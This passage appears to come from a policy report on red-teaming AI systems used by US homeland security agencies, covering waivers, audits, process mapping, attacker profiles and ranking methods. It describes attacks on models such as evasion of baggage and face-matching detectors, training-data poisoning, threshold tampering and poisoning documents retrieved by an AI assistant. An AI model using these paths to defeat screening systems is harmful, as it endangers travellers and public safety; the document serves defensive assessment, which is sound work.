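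An agency may also lawfully skip some of the practices. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a specific use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where law and policy allow. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. If staff act on a pilot's output, an attacker can exploit the pilot as readily as a finished system.

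### Systems outside the high-impact category

The seven practices apply only if the agency classes a use as high-impact. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including biometric identification and weapons detection in law enforcement, and risk assessments of foreign nationals. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the Chief AI Officer why the output is not a principal basis for a decision. Nextgov reported that DHS classed 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses as high-impact in the January 2026 inventory.

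DHS excludes the border surveillance towers described earlier from the category on the grounds that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" it has learned to detect. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that this reasoning is wrong because the alerts determine where agents go. Froude is concerned with the rights of the people agents then stop.

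The argument is even stronger for an intruder who wants to avoid detection, because agents have no alert to review when a tower misses someone. Vought's list of risks includes an AI application that "silently declines to take an action". But under the memorandum, AI can also be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. Froude's claim that agents are "entirely dependent" on the towers probably goes too far, since they also have patrols and ground sensors. A process test could measure how much they depend on the towers.

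### Changes since 2025

M-25-21 remains in force, with later additions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with its principles. That memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Its principles concern accuracy and political neutrality, so they do not fill the gap in adversarial testing.

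DHS revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the Chief AI Officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can do so without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Asked about a surveillance contract, an ICE spokesperson said the agency's use of AI is subject to governance and reporting requirements.

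A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the new power does not override the conditions in M-25-21. It mostly affects requirements DHS adds beyond OMB's minimum. If DHS added an adversarial testing requirement to the directive, a single official could waive that requirement.

Under the revised directive, DHS must also share its custom-developed models and code with other agencies and publish AI code as open-source software. Bowman welcomed the transparency but warned that one component will adopt a model that another built and reviewed for a different mission. Bowman was concerned about privacy and civil rights, but an attack test designed for one mission may also fail to cover another. Publication can also help attackers learn about a system. M-25-21 exempts code whose release would create an identifiable security risk, so an assessor needs to find out what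 DHS has released before deciding how much knowledge to assume an attacker has.

### The testing plans of 2024

DHS once planned to go further than OMB requires. Federal News Network (2024) reported that the department's 2024 AI roadmap called for a "federated AI testbed" through which the Science and Technology Directorate would offer independent assessments to components and other homeland security operators. The first stage would include an initial use case and a five-year plan. The directorate would also set up a working group on testing and publish an action plan for evaluating AI-enabled systems, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

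Duo's *DHS Charts Out AI Security Strategy* describes another part of the roadmap, a "HackDHS for AI Systems" exercise in which vetted researchers would look for security flaws in DHS systems that use AI. AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reported that the chief information security officer would host a HackDHS exercise in 2024.

Public sources do not show whether the testbed opened or the AI exercise took place. The directorate's fiscal year 2026 budget request included $180,000 for one AI expert in its AI testing and evaluation activity, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025). The request suggests that some of the work continued, but it is not evidence of a working test facility.

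The two plans would have produced different kinds of evidence. HackDHS searched for vulnerabilities in IT systems, which is a component test. An independent testbed could have included officers in its tests if DHS components had lent it their staff.

### Audits of how DHS governs AI

In early 2025, the Inspector General reported on whether DHS had developed and implemented AI policies. The office praised DHS for appointing a Chief AI Officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reported that DHS agreed with all 20 recommendations.

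The audit found limited evidence that DHS complied with privacy and civil liberties requirements, and no formal process for validating the data in the AI inventory, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Biometric Update itself criticised DHS for relying on vendors' self-assessments when approving commercial generative AI tools. A self-assessment is especially weak evidence that a tool can withstand attacks, since the vendor may not know how staff will use the tool or who will try to manipulate it.

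GAO had raised the problem of inventory accuracy in 2024. It made eight recommendations to DHS, the first of which was to verify what components submit to the inventory. DHS agreed, but GAO kept that recommendation open until it could confirm what the department had done, so the open status does not mean that DHS did nothing.

These audits examined governance and do not show whether an attack on any DHS system would succeed. They do indicate how far outsiders can trust the department's records. The 66 uses that the Inspector General found missing from the public inventory included ICE's facial recognition system. But they were listed in an internal inventory, so DHS knew about these systems and could have tested them.

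### What the inventory shows about testing

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. DHS published no update by the deadline. It had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, but Brookings researcher Darrell West said the shutdown did not excuse the delay. An updated inventory, dated June 12, appeared in July with most of the risk management fields for DHS's high-impact uses now completed. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

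GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. That finding did not establish how well any system worked, as EconoTimes pointed out in *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), written for the legal forum Just Security, that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency, and that the public could not judge the risks of specific systems from the inventory.

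The two verdicts are compatible because GAO reviewed the filing before the April deadline and before DHS edited many entries in July. Even a complete entry would not show whether a system can withstand attack. The risk management fields follow OMB's practices, so an agency can truthfully report that it tested a system before deployment even if nobody tried to deceive the system.

### Tests withheld and tests never done

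When DHS publishes no result, it may have run a test and kept the outcome secret, or nobody may have run one. Secrecy is often justified. For example, a report that a certain disguise fools the arrivals camera half the time would help impostors. For a few systems, the inventory gives some evidence of which explanation is more likely.

CBP's "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" is the clearest case of an assessment being removed from the public record. In January, CBP listed the use as high-impact and filled in its risk management sections. In July, it decided that the use was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted those sections. Bowman told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." The deleted entries indicate that CBP did some risk management work, but they don't show that this work included a test attack.

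ICE's licence-plate reader appears to have gone into use before ICE finished assessing it. The tool became operational in September 2025, and its safeguard fields in the January inventory read "in-progress". In July, ICE deleted those fields and reclassified the tool as a pilot, which may exempt it from the practices. ICE may have finished the assessment, but the inventory doesn't show that it did.

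In its entry for Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. Even if CBP tested them thoroughly, it may not have tested them in the street, where ICE agents use the app. ICE also states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no results, EconoTimes reported.

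A published waiver would be the best evidence that an agency had skipped a required practice. DHS described its waiver procedure in its 2025 compliance plan but did not make clear whether it had granted any waivers, according to FedScoop. Even a complete list of waivers would not show whether agencies had done adversarial testing, because OMB never required it and agencies do not need a waiver to skip it.

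For the surveillance towers and TSA's baggage algorithms, the public record does not show whether anyone has tested the full process against a deliberate attack on the AI. DHS could reduce this uncertainty without helping attackers. For each system, it could publish who ran the latest test and when, whether the testers tried to deceive the model, and whether front-line staff took part, while keeping methods and success rates secret.

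## Setting the scope: the mission, the process map and the attacker

Before anyone tests a baggage checkpoint against deliberate attack, the assessor has to identify what could go wrong, which steps could allow it, and who might try to cause it.

### Working back from the mission failure

The assessor starts with the failure the agency most wants to prevent and states it as an observable event, such as "a prohibited item reaches the aircraft cabin" for a checkpoint. "The algorithm misses an item" is not a good starting point, because an officer may still find the item, and an item can reach the cabin without any error by the algorithm.

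The assessor next lists the decisions that could let the failure happen. An officer might clear a bag without opening it, or hand it back before a search is complete. A supervisor might keep a lane open after the detection software has failed. For each decision, the assessor asks whether the person would have acted differently if the model had given a different output. If so, an attack on the model could change that decision. Some of these decisions are easy to overlook because nobody consciously makes them. For example, a bag that raises no alarm may roll on to its owner.

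The assessor then repeats the exercise for other failures, such as a checkpoint that has to close. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* notes that attackers may try to slow an AI system down or flood it with false positives. At a checkpoint, a flood of false alarms might lead officers to rush searches or a supervisor to switch off the algorithm, and either response could let a prohibited item through.

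### Drawing the process map

The process map follows an input from the point where an outsider can influence it to the point where somebody acts on the result. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual flow. A sensor captures data, software prepares the data for the model, and the model produces a result, which the system stores and displays to someone who makes a decision. Testers can look for weaknesses at each handover.

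A working system also needs components that keep the model up to date. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a typical system, including the store of raw data, the labelling of examples, the repository of trained models, and the monitoring that detects a fall in performance. A research prototype usually lacks several of these, so a test on a developer's computer may not cover them.

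The following map of a baggage inspection line is illustrative, and a real line may divide the work differently.

| Step | Who controls it | What the assessor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bag and contents | Passenger | What can a passenger change, and can they come back and try again? |
| Scanner | Manufacturer, maintenance staff | Who can adjust it or replace parts? |
| Image preparation | Manufacturer | Who can change the software, and does it remove detail that officers need? |
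| Detection model | Manufacturer or outside developer | Which version is running, and who can replace it? |
| Alarm threshold | Agency, through a settings file | Who can change it, and would anyone notice? |
| Human decision | Officer, supervisor | What happens to a bag that raises no alarm? |
| Fallback | Supervisor | What do staff do when the software is down, and for how long can they keep it up? |
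| Logging | Agency, manufacturer | Does the log include bags that the system cleared? |
| Retraining | Agency, developers | Which images go into the next version, and who labels them? |

Thresholds should have their own row because someone who can edit a settings file may not need to deceive the model. Smith and colleagues include changing thresholds, replacing the saved model and altering its data among the ways to subvert a system. A laboratory test at the approved threshold would not reveal that someone had raised it at one airport.

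The fallback is also a process, with its own staff and weaknesses, so a box marked "manual screening" on the process map is not enough to describe it.

Logging affects what the agency can learn after an attack. If the system keeps only the images that raised an alarm, a successful attack leaves no image to examine, and investigators can't estimate how many similar attacks came before it.

In some systems, people label data from daily operation and developers use it to retrain the model, which connects the end of the process to the beginning. If a baggage line used officers' decisions as labels, and both the algorithm and the officer missed a dangerous item, the image of that bag would enter the training data labeled as harmless. One such image would probably have little effect, but an attacker might supply many. The 2025 threat survey calls this real-time data poisoning and says that the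 incoming data needs continuous monitoring.

A process map based only on official documents is unlikely to be accurate. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval or record. For example, an officer who asks a public chatbot about an unfamiliar object adds an unlisted model to the process. The assessor therefore needs to watch several shifts, including a busy one, and ask staff what they do when the official procedure is too slow.

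### Sandia's eight steps

Smith and colleagues, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, adapted a general red-teaming method to systems with a machine-learning component. It has eight steps:

1. **Define the goal and scope.** The team relates the assessment to the system's purpose, describes the possible attackers and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. **Staff the team.** It needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system and its field of use.
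3. **Gather information.** Team members study the documents, interview developers and search public sources for details that could help an attacker.
4. **Discover and scan.** They work out how the system runs and configures the model, and where somebody could interfere with it.
5. **Identify vulnerabilities.** They look for weaknesses in the model and its supporting software, and plan how to test them.
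6. **Carry out the tests.** They record the effects on the model and on the steps after it.
7. **Analyse the impact.** They judge how far each weakness harms the system's purpose, and return to an earlier step if they find a gap.
8. **Report.** They recommend fixes and state what they could not assess.

The first four steps set the scope, and step 7 lets the team revise it, since the team may discover a retraining loop or an undocumented fallback only after testing has begun. A later section covers the technical tests in steps 5 and 6.

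Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers and the people who run the mission, so that members can report bad results without risking their careers. A manuscript version of their paper sets out the same eight steps without this requirement. Independence is particularly important under the federal rules described earlier, which let the official responsible for a programme accept its risks. But the team still needs advice from people who know the work. For a baggage line, it should include someone who has recently worked as a screening officer but does not report to the checkpoint's managers.

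The method also rates how much the team needs each kind of access. The team cannot complete the relevant part satisfactorily without a "critical" item, while a "medium" item is nice to have.

| Overall rating | Items |
|---|---|
| Critical | Training data, evaluation data, model source code, trained model, deployed model, system components, operational environment |
| High | Source code for handling data, system inputs, data processing, data storage |
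| Medium | Documentation, developers, end users |

The rating for end users is reasonable for assessing the machine-learning component. It is far too low for assessing the process, because estimating how often officers miss the model's errors requires access to officers. The paper also rates the operational environment as critical for assessing the supporting infrastructure but low for assessing attacks on the model. The low rating is hard to reconcile with physical attacks such as RAND's printed patches, which worked only at short range.

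Vendors may refuse to share some of the critical items. The team can then use substitute data or build a copy of the system. A copy also lets testers change the code without damaging the system in service. Smith and colleagues say the report should explain which resources were missing and what risk their absence introduces. Otherwise, if the team never had the training data, a buyer could mistake its failure to find a backdoor for proof that none exists.

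Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, add that the agreement with the system's owner should cover objectives, access, assumptions, limits on disruption, and how the team will disclose any vulnerabilities. They applied their framework to an uncrewed vessel that the Royal Navy uses for experiments. To avoid damaging it, they put a mock-up of its AI software on a second craft that they could more easily risk, and tested attacks on the collision model at sea. A spare inspection lane could serve the same purpose at an airport, provided that it uses the same settings as the lanes in use and the team notes any differences.

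Both methods leave the full conventional security assessment to another team. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from the National Academies' report on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. The scope therefore has to name the team responsible for the conventional assessment and set out how the two teams will share results.

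### Three ways to find attack paths

The assessor can use a process map to trace the paths from an attacker's first action to the mission failure. Attack graphs, system-theoretic analysis and catalogues of known techniques each help with a different part of this task.

**Attack graphs** represent an attack as a set of facts linked by rules. A rule applies only when all its preconditions hold, but an attacker may reach the same position through any of several rules. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds these graphs from network scans and databases of known software flaws. They added facts about machine learning, such as which data trains which model. In their version, an attacker can evade a model by querying it repeatedly if five conditions hold: the attacker is malicious, the model exists, the model is vulnerable to evasion, the attacker can query it,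 and the attacker knows what task it performs.

Their example has a public web server, a prediction service, and a store of training data behind a firewall. Every hour, the system trains a new model and puts it into service. The program found two paths to a wrong prediction:

- The attacker poses as a legitimate customer, queries the prediction service and develops an input that evades the model.
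- The attacker takes over the web server through a software flaw, uses it to reach the data store, alters the training data through another flaw, and waits for the system to retrain the model.

A test of the model alone could find the first path but not the second. A conventional security team might find both software flaws without realising that these flaws could change the model's predictions. The graph shows that connection, and Bitton and colleagues also use it to score the severity of each path.

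The graph can contain only techniques that somebody has written rules for. To keep the example readable, the researchers considered one of their eight threat categories and two of their 21 attack techniques. More importantly for a checkpoint, their model covers computers and data but not staff. An analyst could add a fact such as "the officer does not open the bag", but would need evidence from the checkpoint to know how often it is true.

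*RL-STPA (2026)* explains that **System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken components. STPA-Sec, its security version, also considers how an attacker could cause a loss of control. According to *SAMD (2026)*, which applies STPA-Sec to AI-enabled medical devices, analysts first identify the unacceptable losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system's control actions. They then work out when each action would be unsafe and what constraints would prevent the losses.

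A control action at the checkpoint is "send this bag for a search". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control (2022)* gives four ways in which such an action can be unsafe. Applied to the bag, they are:

- **Not provided.** A bag containing a prohibited item goes straight to its owner.
- **Provided in the wrong context.** The system sends so many harmless bags for a search that officers start to rush.
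- **Wrong timing.** The alarm reaches the officer after the passenger has collected the bag.
- **Wrong duration.** The officer starts the search but stops too soon.

Even if a model flags the right bag, the process can still fail through bad timing or an incomplete search. One possible constraint is that the conveyor holds every bag until the system returns a result. The assessor can then ask who might be able to override the hold.

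STPA-Sec covers hardware, software, physical systems and human operators, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices (2025)*. It is less useful for examining the model's internals or how the model was developed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems (2023)* surveyed earlier applications of STPA and found that most considered only the period after deployment. In all the applications surveyed, the smallest unit of analysis was an entire component. An analyst working this way could record that the detection model might miss an item but would have no particular reason to suspect the synthetic training images.

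The method also takes a lot of expert labour, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design (2025)* points out, and it examines worst cases without estimating how likely they are. *SAMD* uses language models and vulnerability databases to suggest attack scenarios. This may save time, but analysts would still have to check whether each scenario could happen at their site.

**MITRE ATLAS** is a public catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems, based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations (MITRE, 2023). In one case, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. In September 2025, the catalogue contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It has since grown quickly, especially in its coverage of language models and AI agents. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*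 (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE now updates it monthly. Users can filter techniques by maturity to separate those that have worked only in research from those with stronger evidence.

The team can use the catalogue to check whether it has forgotten a known technique. The catalogue is not meant to describe an agency's own process. Because it relies on documented attacks, it is weaker on attacks that nobody has yet reported, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report (2025)* points out. *Securing AI Systems (2025)* lists several attacks missing from it, including property inference. Critics cited in *CORTEX (2025)* say that ATLAS also does not rank attacks by risk. Assessors can partly fill these gaps from incident records and research papers, as *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems (2025)* does.

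Real attack paths usually include steps that have nothing to do with AI. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's red team demonstrated a ten-step attack on a commercial face identification service, combining ordinary techniques, such as obtaining valid accounts, with attacks on the model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security (2026)* recommends using ATLAS for the AI steps and ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, for the others.

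For a homeland security process, STPA-Sec is the best place to start because it begins with the loss and includes the staff. Attack graphs can then trace the digital routes to each unsafe action, and the team can check the two catalogues for known techniques it has left out. A small programme may not have the resources to do all of this, but it could still check its three or four most important decisions for the four kinds of unsafe action. That might take a few days if the right people take part.

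### Describing the attacker

A path that is practical for a criminal organisation may be useless to a lone traveller, so the scope should describe each attacker in enough detail for two testers to agree on what that attacker could do. The illustrative examples below concern the arrivals booth.

| | Lone impostor | Smuggling organisation with a paid insider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enter once under another name | Bring in many people over several months |
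| Access | Their own appearance in front of the camera | The same, plus any systems the insider can use |
| Knowledge | Published information | Settings, staffing and procedures |
| Number of tries | One or two | Dozens, with different travellers |
| Tolerance of being caught | Low, since an arrest ends the plan | High, since the organisers are elsewhere |
| Non-AI route to the same end | Forged document | Insider who waves travellers through |

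Access and knowledge need separate entries. Bitton and colleagues, for example, distinguish an attacker who can read the model file from one who only knows which public model an organisation uses. They also count the ability to alter what a sensor records as a form of access, so a traveller in front of a camera has some access without touching a computer.

An attacker's knowledge of a model may matter less than one would expect. In RAND's image-classifier test, attackers who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as those who knew everything. When Zhang and colleagues tested attackers with partial knowledge, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points if the attacker knew the training data and design but not the model's parameters, by 57 with the training data alone, and by 58 with the design alone. An assessor should not assume from these figures that secrecy is worthless for a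 large commercial system. The researchers recommended repeating the test on models in service. Still, it would be hard to justify limiting the scope to insiders.

The number of tries and the tolerance of being caught work together. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and leads to the attacker's arrest with probability *c*. Otherwise, the attacker goes away free to try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within *n* tries is:

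P(success) = *s* / (*s* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *c*)^*n*]

If an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time and half of all attempts end in arrest, a lone attacker has about a 4 percent chance of ever succeeding, even if they keep trying until they succeed or are caught. If only 5 percent of attempts end in arrest, that chance rises to about 29 percent. An organisation that can replace each arrested traveller can continue after an arrest. If it sends 50 travellers who make one attempt each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent.

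The calculation assumes that neither side learns from earlier attempts, though in practice attackers may improve and officers may start to recognise the method. It still shows why the process map needs to include what staff do after a failed attempt. If officers send a suspicious traveller to another queue without recording the incident, the traveller gets another try.

The last row of the table is a check on whether the attack on the model is worth testing. RAND's researchers found that ordinary methods of hiding objects were often cheaper and more effective than attacks on AI, and Zhang and colleagues recommended estimating what each action would cost an adversary. For an impostor, a forged document may already be cheaper than an attack on the face-matching algorithm. The attack on the model may still be worth testing if it is easier to repeat, harder to trace or likely to become cheaper.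 The agency also needs to compare the routes again after it improves its document checks, because the impostor's best option may have changed.

### A scope drawn around the product

Agencies often buy AI as a product, but assessing only what the vendor delivers can miss attacks that work through the process around it. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an electricity transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to help staff diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant retrieves information from manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A staff member who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure.

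The assistant could have passed if the vendor had tested it with accurate manuals. The attack enters through documents that the vendor may not control and succeeds because of a decision by someone outside the vendor. An assessment limited to the product would exclude both the documents and the decision. It would also exclude other tools, which Thapa and colleagues say may reuse the false information and delay recovery.

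TSA's Answer Engine, the chatbot that gives procedures to front-line staff, has a similar structure. If somebody altered a source document, the chatbot could accurately repeat the false procedure, and a product test that compared its answers with its sources would mark the answer correct. To find the problem, the assessor would need to include in the scope the people who can edit the documents, the officer who reads the answer, and any supervisor who might notice that the procedure had changed.

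The assessment should cover every step from the first thing an attacker can affect to the mission failure, whoever owns those steps. If the team can't cover them all, perhaps because an airline or a foreign government controls part of the process, it should write down each excluded step, who owns it, and what the assessment assumes about it. For example, a component test can assume that officers open every bag that raises an alarm, provided the report states this assumption and the agency assigns someone to find out whether it is true.

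## Ranking possible attacks before testing

Even a simple baggage line may have dozens of attack paths, and a team with a few weeks and one spare lane can test perhaps three or four of them. The team therefore has to estimate before testing which paths are most likely to lead to serious harm. Researchers have published several methods that help. Some rank attacks on one system, some rank attack techniques in general, and others catalogue the weaknesses that attacks exploit.

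### How FRAME scores an attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated method for people who know their own system well but have not studied attacks on machine learning. The system's owner names one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 multiple-choice questions. Eleven are about how much harm particular failures would do, eighteen are about conditions that help or hinder the attacker, such as how easily they could alter the training data, and four are about the model and its task. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system, and the software converts the answers about harm and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1.

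FRAME also uses a table that lists known attacks, the conditions each one needs and the harms it can cause. For evidence of the attacks' past success, it uses a database of results from academic papers published since 2010. A language model extracted these results, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

The software calculates each attack's score in stages:

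1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
2. **Past success.** It averages the success rates from papers that match both the attack and the system. If no paper matches exactly, it uses looser matches and gives the more distant ones less weight.
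3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by past success for each version, then combines the two: *L* = 1 − (1 − *L*<sub>digital</sub>)(1 − *L*<sub>physical</sub>).
4. **Risk score.** It multiplies likelihood by impact and by 10, which gives a score out of 10.

Suppose the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a past success rate of 75 percent, and the physical version has 0.4 and 50 percent. The two likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.2, which combine to 0.68. With an impact of 0.5, the attack scores 3.4.

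The published formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but their formula multiplies (1 − severity) for each harm, so impact falls instead. Two harms, each with a severity of 0.8, would give an impact of 0.04, while two with a severity of 0.2 would give 0.64. Subtracting the product from 1 would match the description. The published rankings mostly put the attacks that owners feared most at the top, so this may be only a misprint, but an agency should check the calculation before it relies on the software.

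Some rules set an attack's score to zero. For example, FRAME drops attacks that need full knowledge of the model if the owner answers that the attacker lacks it. This keeps impossible attacks off the list, but an owner who is wrong about what the attacker knows will remove a real threat without noticing.

The success rates are another weak point, because they come from the research literature. In the tests on commercial cars described earlier, attacks that had often transferred from one research model to another rarely worked on the cars. In FRAME's database, digital attacks succeed more often than physical ones in every field, so a team assessing a checkpoint should at least use physical results.

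### How people judged FRAME's rankings

The researchers applied FRAME to six working systems. These systems scored product reviews, detected malicious email, steered traffic in a mobile network, ranked product photographs, allocated a satellite's communication beams, and judged how relevant products were to a shopper's search. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire. In all six cases, they later broadly agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning discussed each ranking and jointly scored its accuracy. The scores ranged from 8 to 10 out of 10 and averaged 9.

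Both groups were responding to a ranking they had been shown, and it is easy to agree with a plausible list. The developers had also supplied the answers used to produce it. The evaluation would have been more convincing if the experts had ranked the attacks themselves before seeing FRAME's list, or if somebody had carried out the attacks. It shows that the rankings looked sensible to informed people, but not that they predict which attacks would work.

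In five of the six systems, the top-ranked attack was one where the attacker repeatedly varies an input and observes the system's decision. A seller can do this easily by uploading one photograph after another, but an attacker at a checkpoint would have to present bag after bag to the same officers. FRAME has no question about how many tries an attack needs, and the experts recommended adding one.

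Shapira and colleagues also showed how to update a ranking after a fix. They assumed that the model that scores product reviews had been retrained to resist deceptive inputs, cutting the attacks' success rate to 30 percent. The top two scores fell from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, and an attack that slows the system down moved into first place at 2.849. Because a fix can change the order in this way, a team should rank the paths again after each one. However, the calculation exaggerates the benefit, because the original score already includes a success rate and the update multiplies that score by the new rate instead of replacing the old one. If retraining cut an attack's success rate from 60 to 30 percent, the score should halve, but this method would cut it by 70 percent.

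### Attacks, systems and weaknesses

Shabtai had earlier worked on a scoring method with Bitton and colleagues, whose attack graphs the previous section described. The method gives each attack technique a severity score, much as security teams already score software flaws. A technique's score is a weighted average of its attributes. To set the weights, eight experts compared attributes in pairs. For instance, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to influence what a sensor records, and by how much. The researchers asked experts whose answers contradicted one another to revise them, then averaged the resulting weights.

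The experts gave more weight to what an attacker needs to have and know than to the attack's impact or success rate. As a result, techniques that require only query access to a model scored as the most severe. Poisoning scored low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call strong. The experts could still be wrong, since people who read the same research may share the same mistakes.

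These general scores also need adjusting for each site. The experts rated denial-of-service attacks as less severe than attacks that tamper with results, but an outage at the border can also weaken security, as described earlier.

A RAND team started from the weaknesses instead. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability across the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to its user interface. It concludes that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because corrupted data can leave a lasting weakness in every system built on it. It also finds that developers can only partly patch many of the vulnerabilities, so operators have to limit what the system can do and monitor it.

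The RAND finding and the low scores that Bitton's experts gave to poisoning can both be right if poisoning is hard to carry out but does widespread and lasting damage when it succeeds. They also cover different technology. The RAND finding concerns generative models, which developers often train on huge amounts of public material that outsiders can influence. An assessor of TSA's Answer Engine chatbot could use the RAND classes as a checklist, but they are less relevant to a model that detects objects in X-ray images.

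A fourth method is to rate how well the organisation protects its data, models and surrounding systems, and to weight the ratings by the importance of the task (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020, *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*).

| Method | Unit | What it can tell an assessor | What the assessor has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | An attack on one system by one attacker | Which attacks on this model to look at first | Staff, fallbacks, conventional intrusions, number of tries |
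| Bitton and colleagues | An attack technique | Which techniques demand least of an attacker | Conditions at the site |
| Alhajjar and colleagues | A weakness in generative AI | Where an attack could enter, and whether a patch would help | Whether any likely attacker could reach it |
| Breier and colleagues | An organisation's AI system and its protections | Which protections are weak or missing | The attackers and their paths |

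None of these methods ranks complete attack paths through a process that includes staff. An assessor can use them to estimate individual steps but then has to rank the paths separately.

### Ranking three paths on an X-ray line

The following example uses invented numbers. A team has scored three attack paths on feasibility, success and impact, each from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Feasibility is how easily someone could carry out the attack, success is how likely the attack would then be to get a prohibited item into the cabin, and impact is how much harm would follow.

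| Attack path | Feasibility | Success | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger disguises an item so that the model misses it | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Someone raises the alarm threshold at one airport | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Someone corrupts the images used to train the next version | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

By this ranking, the team would test the disguise first and the training images last. But the team gave the training-image path a feasibility score of 1 only because it assumed that outside developers guard their images closely. If a visit to one developer led the team to raise that score to 2, the product would double to 50, and the path would move from last to first.

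The order also depends on how the team numbers the scale. These scores are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. If the team thought each level was about twice the one below, it could label the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The products would then be 128 for the disguise, 64 for the threshold and 256 for the training images. The corrupted training images would come first, even though the team's judgments of the paths had not changed.

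In practice, the gaps between levels may be much larger. Anyone with a ticket can try to disguise an item, while perhaps a few dozen people can alter the training images, so a fivefold difference in feasibility is probably far too small. The difference in impact may also be too small, since one path affects a single bag and the other affects every airport that installs the new version. These errors push the ranking in opposite directions, and the product doesn't show which is larger. FRAME has the same problem because it turns answers such as "hard" and "very hard" into numbers, multiplies them, and reports the result to three decimal places, which is far more precise than the original answers.

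The team would do better to estimate quantities that can meaningfully be multiplied, and to give each a range. The table below does this for all the airports that use the model, again with invented numbers.

| Attack path | Times it happens in a year | Items that reach a cabin each time | Expected items a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised item | 10 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Raised threshold | 0.001 to 0.01 | 5 to 50 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
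| Corrupted training images | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 10 to 500 | 0.001 to 5 |

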